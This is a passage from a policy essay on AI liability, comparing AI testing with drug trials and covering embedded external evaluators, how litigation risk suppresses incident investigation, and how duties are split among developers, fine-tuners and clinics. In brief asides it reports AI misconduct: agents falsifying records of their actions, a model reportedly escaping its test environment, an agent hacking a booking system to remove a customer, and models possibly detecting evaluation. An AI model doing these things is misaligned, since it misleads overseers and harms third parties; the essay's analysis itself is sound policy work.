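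Under the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, 2,000 of them could be harmed. Trials also tend to leave out some patients who will later take the drug, such as people with several other illnesses.

Rushed approvals seem to leave more safety problems to be found later. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that later safety problems were more common among drugs the FDA had approved through an accelerated route or close to a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69 per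 cent), typically after about two years. This figure is not directly comparable with Downing's 32 per cent, because most of the actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing did not count.

Twelve of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required follow-up studies with safety analyses were later subject to a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 other drugs. The FDA may have required those analyses because it already had concerns, but Mooghali and colleagues think the difference suggests that active monitoring finds harm that would otherwise go unnoticed.

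The trials were still useful. They had kept other drugs off the market, and only three of the 222 drugs that reached it were withdrawn for safety reasons. Most of the remaining 219 had no new safety problem of this kind, and when one did emerge, the FDA usually issued a warning.

A rare fault may show up sooner in AI than in a drug, if someone is looking, because a popular model can handle a billion requests in much less than 4.2 years. But a developer may replace or retrain its model within months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule, so evidence from last year's use may reveal little about the version people use now. AI developers also generally don't have to run anything like a clinical trial before release, so their testing probably misses more than the drug figures suggest.

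### What outside testers add

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the tests, scores the results and decides what to publish. Two leading companies have recently let outsiders do part of this work.

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help rivals or criminals. Outsiders can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

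OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to how far to trust a developer's tests, because its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study training and internal use as well as tests (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

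The wider access matters because outsiders used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it uses the model.

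How much the public learns still depends on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether a model was safe to release, but it illustrates this dependence. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but allowed METR to say so. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

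Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator, and some do not. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and dependent on access that the company can take away. He says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

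Gyges goes too far when he says METR is no meaningful check. He wrote before METR's report came out, and the committee could question Anthropic about the redactions because METR had disclosed them. But METR can only publish, and cannot keep a model off the market the way the FDA can with a drug.

Outside testers face the same statistical limits as the developer, and a model may also detect that they are testing it. They mainly give others a reason to believe that the developer has described its evidence honestly. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful in court, because each side's expert could run them again.

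### What weight to give the evidence

In a negligence case, a court should treat good testing as relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care, but not as conclusive. California's SB 813 takes the same position on audits that meet the state's standards. The court would ask whether the developer tested for the danger that caused the harm, whether it tested a version like the one in use, and what it did about the results. Good tests before release would not excuse a developer that later ignored complaints about wrong doses.

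The table suggests how much weight common kinds of evidence deserve.

| Evidence | That the developer took care | That the model is safe in use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own conventional tests found nothing | Some, if they covered the danger at issue | Little |
| A replay of recent real conversations found few failures | Strong for similar uses | Moderate for common failures, little for rare ones |
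| Independent evaluators checked the tests and the underlying evidence | Strong, if they could publish their reasons | Moderate, and only for the uses they examined |
| Tests found a danger and the developer released the model unchanged | Strong evidence of carelessness, unless it had a good reason | Strong evidence that the danger is real |

None of these justifies a full defence, even when the developer has published everything. At most, they could support a safe harbour limited to a particular danger that independent evaluators had tested for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims, which would suit such a rule. Nobody can check a general claim that a model is safe, but an evaluator can check a specific one, such as that a model with a calculator converts pounds correctly at least 9,999 times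 in 10,000.

A regulator can ask for more than a court because it doesn't have to wait for an injury. It could require developers to predict how often a model will make certain serious mistakes, then measure the real rate after release with the same method, as Williams and colleagues did. If a developer predicted two dangerous dosage errors per 100,000 answers but found 35 per 100,000 in its logs, the regulator could order a correction without having to show that anyone had been harmed.

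## Does the threat of lawsuits discourage testing and reporting?

If the developer in the pharmacy example had found the dosage error before release, the boy's family could use the test result against it. A developer that never ran the test would have no result to hand over.

### How liability can reward ignorance

Ramakrishnan points out that a company already has commercial reasons not to look too hard for dangers in its product, because bad results can frighten customers and attract critics. The prospect of lawsuits gives it another reason. A record of the danger helps victims prove that the product caused their injuries. It also shows that the company knew of the risk, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. The company may hope that its testing will count as reasonable care, but it cannot get that benefit without also creating evidence that could be used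 against it. Once it has seen a warning sign, it also has a reason not to investigate further or tell anyone.

The threat of lawsuits discourages investigation most when the harm has already happened. Suppose a developer suspects that its model has poisoned 200 children, causing $1 million in harm to each family. Without an investigation, each family has a one-in-ten chance of proving its case, so the developer expects to pay $20 million. An investigation would cost $1 million and prevent 50 more poisonings, but its written findings would raise each family's chance to six in ten and the expected damages to $120 million. Preventing the 50 poisonings would save the developer only $5 million in expected damages. Investigating would therefore leave it about $96 million worse off, even though it would spare other families $50 million in harm.

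Testing before release is usually worthwhile for a developer, because the model has not yet harmed anyone and fixing a fault cheaply can avoid the lawsuits altogether. Testing is less attractive if the fault would be expensive to fix, because a developer that knows of a danger and releases the model anyway is in the worst legal position.

Strict liability and negligence distort developers' decisions about testing and reporting in different ways. Under strict liability, victims need to prove only that the model caused the harm, so evidence that it can cause such harm is especially damaging to the developer's defense. Evidence of carelessness matters less, though it can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Under negligence, evidence of what the developer knew is more damaging, but the developer can also win the case by showing that it tested well.

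Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used, whereas the developer's own service would have kept logs. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury could at least find that choice careless, but strict liability provides no such deterrent. He concludes that replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem.

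He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can require the makers of those products to run tests. The public also depends heavily on a few AI companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now put some pressure on developers to assess catastrophic risks, but SB 53 would not require them to test for dosage errors.

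### When not looking is careless

A developer that didn't know about a danger can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable developer would have looked for it. Developers seem to understand this. Ramakrishnan found that when people sue over a model's dangerous behaviour, developers defend themselves by saying they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, for example, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough tests, including tests on users' mental health, which it could not have said if it had avoided testing.

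This is a good reply for dangers that everyone expects, although victims may struggle to prove that a test nobody ran would have prevented the injury. But a jury is unlikely to blame a developer for not testing for a danger that no one had thought of, and the public most needs evidence about those dangers. Consciously ignoring a known risk can also lead to punitive damages, while ordinary carelessness leads only to compensation, so a company that fears what it might find may still prefer not to test.

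Although the threat of a lawsuit may suppress some evidence, actual lawsuits can uncover more. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan also cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start American car recalls.

### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

The most direct evidence on this trade-off comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. After a cyberattack, American companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping attorney-client privilege will keep the findings out of court.

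After two court rulings made that protection less certain, many lawyers began avoiding written reports. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers also kept security recommendations out of writing, in case the client ignored one and was attacked again. A report was more likely when the company's security had been good, so the worst security failures were the least documented.

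Courts rarely keep the results of tests done before an attack confidential, yet most of those interviewed thought the risk that this would discourage testing was more theoretical than real. Companies cared more about preventing an attack than about avoiding a damaging document. However, lawyers softened some of the results, and one asked for an alarming assessment to stay in draft.

Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, but the practices are consistent with the calculation about the poisoned children. Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage investigations after harm more than testing beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says there is no reason to think AI will avoid this problem.

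### What General Motors told the regulator

Gene Erickson died in 2004 when the Saturn Ion he was riding in swerved into a tree in Texas. An engineer at General Motors (GM) concluded that the car had most likely lost power, which disabled its airbags. A month later, GM told the road-safety regulator that there might not be enough reliable information to assess the cause, according to documents obtained by The New York Times and described in the Bend Bulletin's *Documents show GM as evasive* (2014).

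Erickson's family was suing GM at the time, and the company cited attorney-client privilege as a possible reason for not disclosing more. In some other cases it wrote, "GM opts not to respond." GM later linked the defective ignition switch to at least 13 deaths. The driver of Erickson's car had pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide and learned only years later that she was not to blame.

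The regulator told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had examined the available information several times and had not found enough evidence of a defect. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the regulator also warned car makers never to use attorney-client privilege to hide critical safety information. A letter published by the Center for Auto Safety said the regulator was also to blame, because it required too little information to reveal the pattern.

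The family's lawsuit gave GM a reason to say little, but so did the cost of a recall and the likely damage to sales. Another lawsuit helped expose the defect. An engineer hired by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, found that GM had redesigned the switch without changing its part number.

### Does compulsory reporting still work?

Data-breach laws suggest that a duty to report can reduce harm even when reports may lead to lawsuits. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used about 20 years of identity-theft complaints to compare provisions that American states adopted at different times. For each state with a provision, he weighted states without it to match that state's complaint rate before the provision, then measured how far the two rates diverged afterward.

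| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify consumers (the basic duty) | −5.55% |
| They must also notify the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.58% |
| They must meet a fixed deadline | −9.32% |
| The duty covers encrypted data if thieves could also decrypt it | −11.46% |
| Victims have an explicit right to sue | −3.40% |
| Companies get no exemption for breaches they judge low-risk | +4.91% |

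Kesari puts the fall in identity theft complaints associated with notifying regulators at about 10 per cent. A right to sue was associated with a small fall, whereas complaints might have risen if lawsuits had led companies to conceal many more breaches. This is only indirect evidence, because he measured complaints and not how candid companies were. Stolen data also tends to surface, whereas a family may never suspect that a model caused an injury.

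Other researchers' findings conflict with some of Kesari's results. According to Kesari, Sullivan and Maniff found that deadlines and encryption rules increased identity theft, and Greenwood and Vaaler found that breach laws had no effect on reports of identity theft.

States that exempt low-risk breaches (last row of the table) typically require the company to investigate before deciding not to disclose one, and Kesari suggests that this may improve security. An AI law could likewise let developers leave minor incidents unreported if they investigated each one and kept a written explanation for officials to inspect.

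### Ways to protect candour

A safe harbour for reporting would protect a developer that admits to a failure, unlike Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect one that publishes its tests. In the usual arrangement, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a company that discovers a violation through systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says incident reporting may be more effective with such protections.

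The drawbacks of a safe harbour depend on what it covers. Waiving government fines takes nothing from victims and weakens deterrence somewhat. But California's fines stop at $1 million per violation, so a waiver would matter little to a developer facing $100 million in lawsuits. Immunity from lawsuits would be a much stronger inducement, but it would stop victims from suing for compensation. A compromise would be to rule out punitive damages, but not compensation, for incidents that a developer reports promptly and fully. Victims would lose any extra award, and deterrence would weaken more than it would from waiving fines. Ramakrishnan warns that compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

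The EU's approach is more modest. The Commission says in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The facts in a report may still help victims, so this statement does them little harm but also gives developers little protection. A Commission template also cannot determine how a national court will treat a report.

Developers gain more from keeping incident reports secret. California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their public-records laws, which protects trade secrets and spares a candid company some bad publicity. But The New York Times used a public-records law to get GM's answers to its regulator, and without that law the public might never have learned how little GM had disclosed. A family can still ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy of a report, but only after suing, and the family may not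 know it has a reason to sue. Keeping reports secret only for a fixed period, perhaps two years, would reduce the loss of information to families and the public.

A company may also worry that showing a lawyer's confidential analysis to a regulator will let private plaintiffs demand it too. Courts disagree about whether it does. Schwarcz and colleagues note that a 2022 federal law removes this risk when operators of critical infrastructure report certain cyber incidents to the government. Extending that rule to AI would take almost nothing away from victims, since they normally cannot see the privileged analysis anyway.

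Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later repairs as evidence much as California's law does, but it also bars plaintiffs from using them to prove that a product was defective. If the developer gave its model a calculator the day after the boy's poisoning, his family would lose persuasive evidence of a defect. They could still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a calculator was feasible if the developer denied it.

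California's highest court doubted that large manufacturers need this protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), it refused to apply the state's similar rule to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by not improving a product, just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury. The court was probably right about repairs, but its reasoning does not address investigations. Many courts apply the repair rule only to the repair, not to the analysis that led to it, and that analysis is what the lawyers in the cybersecurity interviews avoided putting in writing.

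Schwarcz and colleagues would make that analysis confidential whether or not a lawyer directed it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and findings. Under the same rule, an AI developer might have to hand over logs, test results and the model version, but could keep its engineers' frank discussion of what went wrong confidential. Victims would lose access to some revealing documents, but probably lose less than it appears, because fear of lawsuits already stops many such documents from being written.

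### Records and penalties

Rules on keeping data help victims directly. According to act legal, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. They must also track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the traces of a developing incident are easily overwritten. Even if a company never ran a relevant test, its logs may let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

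A broad duty to keep records for years would impose storage costs on the public and reduce its privacy. A parent who asked a chatbot about a child's illness might not want the conversation kept for five years. When a federal court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case, the company objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. A narrower duty could require developers to keep records of tests and agents' actions for years, but to keep personal conversations only when there is a sign of an incident.

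The penalty for not reporting an incident has to be large if the incident might never come out. Suppose reporting would expose a developer to $100 million in damages. If the developer stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability *p*, and the developer then pays the same damages plus a penalty of *F* million dollars. Reporting is cheaper only if *p*(100 + *F*) is greater than 100.

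| Penalty for silence | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 million | More than 99% |
| $35 million | More than 74% |
| $900 million | More than 10% |
| $1.5 billion | More than 6.25% |

The first penalty is California's maximum for one violation. The second is what Yahoo's successor company agreed to pay for failing to disclose a massive data breach, a case cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The last is the EU's maximum, 3 per cent of revenue, for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. Protecting whistleblowers better, or giving outside evaluators access to the company's logs, would make discovery more likely, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

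Penalizing developers only for failing to report incidents could give them even more reason not to look for them, because a developer cannot report what it does not know. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Another of his options would make directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes if the company had not employed independent investigators. Both options would benefit victims, but nervous companies might also send the public more trivial reports.

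He wants independent supervision as well as liability. That supervision would also make it less risky for developers to keep test records, because when every developer must run a test, having run it is poor evidence that a particular developer suspected a problem.

### Evidence from AI developers

The evidence from AI developers' behaviour so far is mixed. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It published this figure even though plaintiffs could use it to show what the company knew. It also published 19 cases of misbehaving agents while facing many lawsuits. But California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with material that was already public.

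Published results don't show which tests a company decided not to run, so the most useful evidence would be internal records of how often staff proposed a test or a written investigation and lawyers stopped it, narrowed it or placed it under legal privilege. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could count these decisions without publishing confidential details, if their agreements allowed it.

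They could also compare how testing has changed for different dangers. Families have filed many lawsuits over suicide and hardly any over biological weapons. If developers cut back their suicide tests relative to their weapons tests as the lawsuits mounted, that would support Ramakrishnan's argument, while a relative increase would support the reply that liability makes companies look harder for problems.

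Researchers could compare reporting before and after California's suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, to see whether OpenAI then disclosed a smaller share of the incidents it found, or wrote fewer root-cause reports, than Anthropic and Google did. This comparison would be imperfect because non-profits sued all three companies that same month. A trial of safe harbours, which GovAI recommends, would be more informative if regulators introduced the protection for some kinds of incident before others. If reports rose only for the protected kinds, that would suggest that fear of legal consequences had been discouraging developers from reporting.

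## Who should answer when one model has many deployers?

The maker of an AI system that looks for bleeding in head scans knows the product's purpose and its users. It can also test the system on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, which is close to how hospitals will use it. If the system misses a bleed, the hospital knows to contact the maker.

The developer of a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out a legal consequence. European law decides whether a change to a high-risk system is substantial by comparing it with what the provider assessed before sale, and a general-purpose system usually has no such assessment to compare with. (His paper belongs to a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, or CERRE, which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those supporting.)

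### A model, a software firm and a clinic

Suppose a software firm pays for access to a general-purpose model and fine-tunes a copy (trains it further) on 5,000 messages from nurses to patients. The firm chooses short, reassuring messages because patients like them. It sells the result to clinics as a tool for drafting replies and tells them that a nurse should check each draft. One short-staffed clinic lets the tool answer patients directly at night.

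A woman writes that she has fallen and hit her head but feels fine. She takes a blood thinner, which makes a bleed inside the skull more dangerous. The original model would have asked about her medicines, but the fine-tuned copy tells her to rest, and by morning a brain haemorrhage has left her disabled.

| | What it could foresee | What it could observe | What it could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customers would build medical tools, and fine-tuning could make a model less careful | The conversation, if it runs the model and may read the logs | The original model, and its checks on fine-tuned copies |
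| Software firm | Reassuring examples might teach the model to skip questions, and a busy clinic might skip the nurse | Its own test results and clinics' complaints | The fine-tuned copy, or a rule that sends every head injury to a nurse |
| Clinic | Some patients who write at night would need urgent care | The woman's medical record and what happened to her | How it uses the tool |

The firm's mistake caused the most direct harm. But only the developer could have known whether other customers' copies had lost the same behavior, and only the clinic could have brought the nurse back.

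Sometimes nobody has made an obvious mistake. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse after surgery. The first vendor then releases an update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the risk scores mean, so the alarm may work less well even though its vendor has changed nothing. Each vendor could show that its own product works. The hospital is best placed to test the combination, but it may not realise that the update calls for a new test.

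### What the developer can monitor

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor it best. It could search automatically for answers about head injuries that never mention medicines, and compare how often they occur in fine-tuned copies and in the original. But contracts with business customers often limit how long the developer may keep conversations and who may read them, and the logs don't show whether the injured person had a haemorrhage after the model gave its advice.

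Schnurr thinks a developer with many API customers may be unable to monitor every use, and that even one with few customers may learn little about how they have built the model into their products. That is a good reason not to expect the developer to know about the clinic's missing nurse. It is a weaker excuse for overlooking a dangerous pattern in the model's answers, because an automatic search could find the pattern without anyone knowing which product the answers came from.

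If the firm runs the model through a cloud company's platform, the conversations may never reach the developer. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that cloud and model-hosting platforms could be crucial to monitoring, although the AI Act barely provides for them. The developer could still require the firm to keep logs and report serious failures as a condition of access, but it would depend on the firm to do both.

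When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer sees none of their conversations. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Open models can also misbehave when no criminal is using them. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cybersecurity researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

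A developer that publishes a model's weights knows it will not be able to monitor or recall them. So it has more reason to find out before release how easily further training removes the model's safeguards, and to give outsiders an easy way to report what they find.

### Where complaints stop

Most complaints would probably reach the clinic first. In the European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers with a problem complained to the retailer or service provider, and far fewer complained to the manufacturer or a public authority.

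The figures cover more than faulty products. *Consumer conditions scoreboard 2023* (2023) explains that interviewers telephoned people across the EU in late 2022 and asked about any problem with goods or services that gave them legitimate cause for complaint, which could include a late delivery. The percentages also exclude people who took no action.

People may report safety problems differently from other complaints. In the UK government's *Consumer attitudes product safety report*, 30 per cent of people affected by a safety issue said they had told the manufacturer and 27 per cent said they had told the retailer. In the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), people with a safety problem were more likely to tell nobody than to tell the business, and least likely to tell the authorities. So the 81 per cent figure is a reasonable guide to where complaints begin, but not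 to how many dangerous faults people report.

A complaint to a clinic reaches the developer only if the clinic passes it to the software firm and the firm passes it on. Suppose 81 patients complain to their clinics. If the clinics and the firm each pass on half of the complaints they receive, about 20 reach the developer. If they each pass on one in ten, the developer will probably hear of one at most. Patients who try to contact the "manufacturer" will probably write to the software firm, because its name is on the product.

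The law does little to ensure that these complaints reach the developer. Schnurr finds that the AI Act places no direct duty to inform the original provider on a company that modifies a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the provider of an AI system must investigate an incident but has no specific duty to report its findings. The firm could therefore discover that fine-tuning had removed the question about medicines, correct its own copy, and leave the developer's other customers to make the same mistake.

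*FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI, found that whoever finds a flaw must report it separately to each company it affects, and that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. A nurse who wanted to warn every affected company would have to contact each one herself, and she probably doesn't know which other firms use the same model.

### How pesticide reports come together

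Pesticides cause similarly scattered harm. A chemical passes from its maker through distributors to farms, and can injure the worker who sprays it or someone who later eats the crop. Wei and Heim describe the "enormous web" of reporting that has developed in response. In the United States it includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies.

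Two features of American pesticide law would be useful for AI. A maker that learns of new evidence of unreasonable harm must tell the Environmental Protection Agency, even after the agency has approved the product. Each product's label carries a registration number, so a doctor who has never heard of the maker can identify exactly what the patient was exposed to.

Software could carry a similar number for the model inside it. Suppose 40 firms build medical tools on one model, and each hears of a single patient with a head injury who got bad advice. Each might reasonably treat its case as a one-off. An authority that received all 40 reports with the same model number would have good reason to question the developer. The authority could keep the list linking numbers to models confidential if firms objected to competitors learning who their supplier is.

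People reporting incidents would also need an obvious place to send their reports. Wei and Heim mention the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. A similar centre for AI could send the nurse's report to the firm, the developer and the medical regulator at the same time.

The comparison is limited because a laboratory can sometimes find a pesticide in a patient's blood, but the only trace of bad advice is in the conversation. The woman's doctors would have to ask what she had read before she went to bed, which few doctors would currently think to do.

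### Tracing an agent

An AI agent can also harm people who never chose to use it and don't know whom to contact. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The gym would want to know who had sent the agent, which company ran it and whose model it used.

The user, the operator and the developer could be three different parties, and the gym would need all of them. The user can explain the instruction, the operator can stop the agent, and the developer can find out whether the model does this for other people. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the public waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face had useful evidence and the developer co-operated. A gym would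 probably have neither advantage.

GovAI's call for more reliable attribution builds on earlier proposals. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested that each running copy of an AI system carry an identifier that others could use to look up information such as its incident history. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) proposed that the user give an agent a digitally signed credential that records who authorised it and what it may do. A booking system could check the credential before letting the agent in, and keep a copy.

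An honest agent that makes a mistake would be easy to trace this way. But an agent that breaks in through a security flaw never presents its credential, and a criminal running a downloaded model can leave the identifier out. The records also have to come from software that the agent can't alter, since in July some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. Websites could refuse agents without identification, but they can't always tell agents from people, and a strict check would make it harder for people to browse anonymously. Identification therefore seems most useful for ordinary commercial agents, whose operators want websites to accept them. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, so these may account for much of the everyday harm.

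### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

Once an investigator knows which companies were involved, the law has to divide the duties among them. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the clinic example, the software firm turned a general-purpose system into a medical tool, so it would probably take over the provider's duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed this part of the Act, and Article 25 will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

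The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* still requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. If the developer had known that fine-tuning often makes its model ask fewer questions, it would have had to tell the firm.

But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A firm that does so anyway would be breaking the developer's terms and working with less information. A separate paragraph requires suppliers of AI models, tools and components to agree in writing on the help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. That paragraph has no such exception, and Schnurr says it is unclear whether a developer that has banned high-risk uses still owes help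 under it. The paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not of open-source general-purpose models, although a developer can hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

It is also unclear when an ordinary customer becomes a provider. Schnurr gives the example of a company that buys a general assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, though they still rank the candidates themselves. If that counted as changing the system's purpose, many deployers would take on duties meant for companies that build high-risk products. Agents make this harder, because an agent might start screening candidates as a step towards a larger goal without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

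Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains a different test for new *models*, under which a company may become the provider if its modification takes a third as much computing as the original training. The firm's modification with 5,000 messages would take far less. Yet Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects with about 6,000 examples, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

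### Component suppliers and altered models

Article 25 allocates regulatory duties but does not settle who compensates the woman. To decide that, an American court might treat the developer as a component supplier. Under the Third Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The rule is meant to ensure that the maker of an ordinary switch does not have to become an expert in every machine that contains one.

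In the clinic example, the court could put the woman's question many times to both the original model and the firm's fine-tuned copy. If the original nearly always asks about medicines and the copy rarely does, the defect came from the firm, and the developer is liable only if it took a substantial part in the fine-tuning, for instance by helping to choose the messages. The claim against Google as a component maker in *Garcia* survived on a similar allegation. If both versions rarely ask about medicines, the woman has a good argument that the component was defective. The test works only if the developer has kept the original version.

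The developer might also have had a duty to warn. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's highest court held that a supplier of raw materials can meet that duty by warning the company that buys them, if the supplier reasonably relies on the buyer to protect downstream users. A developer that told the firm about the effects of fine-tuning could make the same argument, but it would be weaker if the developer knew that its customers usually ignored the warning.

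A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that someone else substantially altered its product. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability allows this defence only if the alteration was unforeseeable and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify, and the developer has the burden of proof. The developer would therefore probably still count as a manufacturer of the model that injured the woman.

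The bill also excludes any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. When the weights are downloadable, that covers nearly every modification, including the removal of safeguards. A developer could be liable for a model that strangers had spent months retraining, if the court also found it defective. This rule would discourage open releases even when they do far more good than harm, though supporters can say that such changes are the predictable result of publishing the weights. A court might do better to ask what the developer could have done to make the dangerous change more difficult.

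Under the EU's new product liability rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Control includes consenting to someone else's modification, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may struggle to argue that a customer's changes were outside its control.

### Sharing the cost

Suppose the woman's losses come to $2 million, and a court finds the developer 20 per cent responsible, the firm 50 per cent and the clinic 30 per cent. The firm has gone bankrupt.

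| Rule | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Woman receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability, and the developer bears the firm's share | $1.4 million | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several liability, and the others split the firm's share in proportion | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2 million |

Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect her full damages from any one of the companies, which then has to recover what it can from the others. If one company is bankrupt, the other companies bear the loss instead of the victim. The rule also gives the developer a reason to ask whether its medical customers are insured, though some developers might refuse to sell to small firms. Many American states have limited the rule. In California, for example, defendants in an ordinary negligence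 case are jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

The Institute's bill would make developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model jointly and severally liable. To divide the cost among them, a court would consider how much each one contributed to the harm, how its decisions contributed to the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the injury. The drafting needs work because the bill makes each company jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct caused the harm, and a defence lawyer could argue that this makes a company liable only for its own share.

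Contracts can shift the cost again, since a developer's terms may require the firm to cover any damages the developer has to pay. The woman can still sue the developer, but the firm then pays the $0.4 million, if it has the money. The bill would void such clauses because, according to the Institute, customers have little ability to test the model or avoid its faults.

That is a good reason to protect the firm from hidden faults in the original model, but it is less persuasive where the customer caused the problem. If the clinic had promised to have a nurse check every answer and then failed to do so, it seems fair for it to cover the resulting losses. Legislators could allow clauses that make customers cover such losses and void the rest.

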